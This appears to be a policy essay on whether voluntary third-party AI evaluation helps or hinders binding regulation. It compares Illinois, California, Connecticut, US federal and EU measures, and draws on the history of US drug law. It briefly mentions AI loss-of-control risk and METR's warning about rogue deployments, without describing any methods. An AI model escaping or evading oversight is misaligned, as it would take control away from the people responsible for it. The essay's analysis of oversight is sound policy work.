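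After weeks of public alarm about AI, the companies' promise to use evaluators gave the Trump administration something to announce instead of a law, much as critics had predicted. But Trump had already dismissed the alarm and would probably have avoided regulation anyway. Evaluators may have made the accord look more substantial than it was without changing what the government did.

A bill to make assessment compulsory was already before Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The policy nonprofit Fathom, which first proposed the IVO model, helped draft the bill. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he had met one of the sponsors to support the IVO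 provision.

The two sponsors' earlier discussion draft, from June, would have protected licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This could help an evaluator publish bad news about a rich company, but it would also protect a careless evaluator whose favourable report misled people.

Anthropic's position has moved back and forth. In 2024, according to the California committee, the company expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but thought people first needed to try out ways of doing it. In June 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the time had come for binding rules. He wanted a qualified third party to test powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. If a model did not meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed".

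Defenders of voluntary evaluation would hope for this change, since a company tried evaluation for a few years and then asked for it to be compulsory. But a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, was much weaker. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

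Amodei's June essay proposed that developers prove they meet a standard before release, while the leaked October bill put the burden of proof on the government. An evaluator who found serious but inconclusive evidence of danger could therefore delay a release under the essay's proposal, but probably not under the bill.

The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Illinois tried to protect its audits from weaker federal rules. As Morrison Foerster explains, developers can comply with federal rules instead of the Illinois ones only if the federal rules also require independent audits. But Congress could override that condition along with the rest of the Illinois Act.

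### Europe's stronger sanctions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A developer can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that it complies. The code calls for independent outside evaluation unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding. The European Commission can demand changes, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the European market. These powers are much stronger than any in the American state laws. A bad evaluation doesn't trigger these sanctions automatically, because officials must first decide that the evidence justifies them.

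| Measure | What developers must do | Who chooses the evaluator | What can follow from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | Publication, and modest fines if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | The developer, if it wants an audit | Use as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut's pilot | Nothing | The developer, from up to five that the state approves | Presumably no help from the audit in court |
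| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Undergo an assessment every six months | The Commerce Department oversees licensing | No consequence in Kalkar and colleagues' summary |
| White House accord | Nothing | The developer | No legal consequence |
| Anthropic's leaked bill (proposed) | Undergo outside evaluation | Presumably the developer | A block on the model, if a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent |
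| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate models and reduce serious risks; signatories also use outside evaluators | The developer | Required changes, large fines or withdrawal |

In Europe, a regulator can force developers to act on evaluations, so the critics' statement that no regulation does this is out of date there. It is still nearly true in the United States. Illinois can punish a company for breaking its own promises, but no American law in the table requires a model to pass an outside evaluation before release.

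### Why Illinois kept the audits

The best evidence that evaluators helped produce a mandate comes from Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that a working group of lawmakers researched whether anyone could do the audits the bill would require. Didech said they had found a developing "ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

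This is almost exactly how defenders expected evaluators to help. Legislators had a practical doubt about the mandate, and the existence of people doing similar work helped to remove that doubt. It doesn't show that evaluators gave lawmakers the idea, because the audit requirement was already in the bill. We also don't know how much the specialist firms mattered, since the big accounting firms would have existed anyway.

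Didech may have been too optimistic about the field's capacity. CNBC quoted Kevin Werbach, who heads an AI accountability lab at the Wharton School, as saying in October that the evaluation ecosystem was "not robust enough right now". METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Lawmakers postponed the requirement from 2027 to 2028, which gives the field more time to grow.

Evaluators helped make the law practical, but they don't seem to have been the main reason its supporters wanted it. When Pritzker signed the bill, Didech cited what he described as the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack that had used AI against a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, similarly spoke of AI's risks to humanity, according to CIO Dive.

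The industry's objections also fit the defenders' prediction better than the critics'. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The Business Software Alliance raised a similar concern about AB 1405 in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records the alliance's view that the audit industry was still developing and audits were expensive.

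Both groups argued that evaluation wasn't ready, not that voluntary evaluation had made a law unnecessary. This objection gets weaker as evaluators develop better methods and agree on standards, so voluntary work could remove one of the opponents' main arguments. Companies may say other things in private.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0. They already did much of what it would require, and may have wanted competitors to have to do the same, or preferred a mild law now to a stricter one later. Schweikert reports that lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, a state agency and an AI safety group. The changes included details of the audit and protections for company secrets. A law is still binding if developers helped to shape it, but their support for this bill is little evidence of how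 they would react to a mandate that could stop a release.

Evaluators can also make legislation harder to pass. Leicht points out that some donors fund both evaluators and policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, an overlap that opponents can easily attack. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's SB 1047 and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually dealt with the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced support for the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

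It is harder to tell whether evaluators have drawn money away from campaigns for binding rules. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, compared with commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. The first American audit mandate passed in the same period, so the growth of evaluation evidently didn't stop every campaign from succeeding. But some of METR's donors might otherwise have funded campaigns that achieved more.

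### Getting used to alarming results

Leicht makes a subtler version of the argument that voluntary evaluation takes the place of rules. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he argued that each time a company releases a model despite worrying test results, officials and the public learn that nobody has to act on such results. He called this "normalizing inaction".

Leicht thinks that if evaluators' results show that present models are seriously dangerous, they should demand that companies stop. But he believes the results only show where the technology is heading, and that dramatic claims about present models are therefore exaggerated. In either case, a sceptic can later say that evaluators worried about o1, OpenAI released it anyway, and nothing terrible happened.

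An invented example shows how quickly this could damage trust. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an evaluator's alarms mean something. If they do, 20% of models that cause an alarm will do visible harm within a year. If they don't, only 1% will. After five alarms and no visible harm, the official should lower the 50% to about 26%:

P(alarms mean something) = (0.80⁵ × 0.50) / (0.80⁵ × 0.50 + 0.99⁵ × 0.50) ≈ 0.26

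This official is behaving sensibly, because an alarm that is never followed by harm is less credible. But if the sixth model causes visible harm, the official's confidence should recover quickly, from 26% to about 87%.

The official loses trust only if they take each alarm as a prediction about the current model. If the evaluator had said that the danger would arrive only with models two or three years later, a year without incident would not be evidence against the warning. This is a good reason for evaluators to say, as Leicht proposes, whether a result concerns the present model or a later one. He also wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to releasing it without limits. The recommendation could come from a separate body that considers several evaluators' results.

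Events in 2026 support part of Leicht's argument. METR's warning in May about rogue deployments drew much less political attention than the Hugging Face break-in or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, as we would expect if politicians had learned to ignore test results. But politicians may never have paid much attention to test results, and there is no earlier period of strong reactions to compare with.

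The public remains concerned about AI's dangers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. Support would presumably be lower if evaluators had persuaded most people that companies were already under control, though the poll doesn't measure what people would have thought without evaluators.

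Laws could reduce the problem or make it worse. An Illinois auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, and the lead auditor must sign the report, so readers will get something closer to a verdict than most voluntary evaluations provide. But if an auditor finds serious violations and the attorney general does nothing, officials will be ignoring a formal finding under their own law, which would normalise inaction more than any system card could.

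### What happened with American medicines

The defenders claim that people have to be able to test a technology before anyone can have the authority to require testing. American drug regulation is a good case for checking this claim, because a voluntary private evaluator existed long before companies had to prove that new drugs were safe.

In 1905, the American Medical Association set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Drug companies could submit products to the council, which published its judgements and let accepted products carry a seal. A company that didn't want the scrutiny could sell its drugs without the seal.

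In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for infections, after checking its flavour but not whether it was poisonous. The solvent, diethylene glycol, killed more than 100 people. The American Medical Association's laboratory quickly identified the poison, and federal inspectors tracked down most of the remaining stock. But the government could seize it only on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none.

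A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. In 1938, after the deaths, Congress passed a law that required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. An application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days.

Chemists and doctors knew how to test for poison before the 1938 law, and their knowledge made the law workable. But they had known how for decades, and Congress passed such a law only after a disaster. The council's voluntary seal didn't prevent the mandate, but it doesn't seem to be what persuaded Congress to pass it either.

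In US drug regulation, the 1962 reforms are an example of legal authority coming first. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more evidence. After the scandal, Congress required companies to prove their drugs effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling them.

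The FDA had let thousands of drugs onto the market since 1938 without proof that they worked, and it didn't have the staff to review them all. In 1966, it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which organised panels of outside experts. By 1984, the FDA had reached decisions on about 3,400 products and found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

A legislature doesn't have to wait until regulators have full capacity. The 1962 drug law set a demanding standard, and the people and methods to enforce it slowly followed. The weaker 1938 law also helped, because it let Kelsey hold up thalidomide and gave Congress something to build on. This history supports defenders who want to start with modest laws and strengthen them. It gives less support to relying on voluntary evaluation, because the important improvements came through successive laws.

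Lawmakers writing AI rules are in a harder position than Congress was in 1938, when a laboratory could show that a solvent was poisonous. No test can yet show that a model will not cause a catastrophe. A strict AI law today would be more like the 1962 drug law, because regulators would still have to work out much of the testing method. Companies might wait years for a decision, or officials might approve models on poor evidence to avoid the delay.

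### Mandates that developers control

Developers can largely control even a compulsory audit. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a system of IVOs could look independent while working "largely on developers' terms". They think lawmakers are moving faster than the people designing the institutions, and that a badly designed mandate would make the present arrangement permanent.

The Illinois Act gives grounds for this worry. Under the Act, the developer chooses the auditor, sets its own thresholds, and decides what to redact before publishing the report. It can make the auditor work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of this is reasonable for a company with secrets to protect, but the Act doesn't provide for a neutral body to settle disputes over access, and it doesn't require auditors to be licensed.

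Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits were also compulsory, but the plants chose and paid the auditors, who missed or hid most violations. Illinois has some extra safeguards, including the ban on payments that depend on results, but it does not assign auditors randomly, pay them from a common fund or routinely recheck their work.

A mandate could lower the average quality of evaluation. A developer that invites METR voluntarily may want the credibility of a demanding evaluator, but one that is required to hire an evaluator and sees no benefit in it may prefer whoever is cheapest and least troublesome. If the public regards both evaluations as "independent", the lenient evaluator will benefit from the reputation that stricter ones have built.

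Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing starts, an IVO should write down its questions, its methods and the information it needs. An oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate, and a neutral arbitrator would make the final decision if the developer objected. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding information.

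They also want IVOs to retest a system after the developer says it has fixed a problem. Apollo did not get to retest the final version of Claude Opus 4. A finding would apply only to the version and uses the IVO had examined, which would make it harder for a company to present one favourable test as approval of everything it sells.

Illinois and California could each supply part of what the other lacks. If Illinois accepted only auditors that California had designated, developers would have less freedom to choose a lenient one. But California's system is also open to industry influence, because its law allows companies to pay the IVOs that assess them and requires the working groups that advise on the criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' expertise would be useful, but they would also help decide who is qualified to inspect their employers.

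### How much assurance should a law require?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that could help lawmakers write a demanding law before the science is finished. They recommend the lowest level, today's best practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and want the companies closest to the state of the art to soon reach the second level, which involves deeper access.

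A law could require the second level from the leading developers now, and the third once a regulator decides that auditors can provide it. Legislators wouldn't have to specify tests that might be obsolete in a year, and developers would know that the requirements would rise. Brundage and colleagues want companies to try out the higher levels with auditors in the meantime. This voluntary work would help prepare for binding rules.

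The Illinois audits have some features of the second level, since auditors will see unredacted documents and assess a developer's internal controls. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against the industry's best practices as well as its own policies, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed the Act and its own framework.

They also doubt that an occasional audit is enough, because changes to an AI system can make parts of the audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want a thorough periodic review of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They also want extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. At METR's current estimate of the trend, the best models' time horizon grows about sevenfold between annual audits.

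Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. Illinois has no such body, but its emergency management agency must report on AI safety every year and recommend any changes to the Act. The first report is due by January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins.
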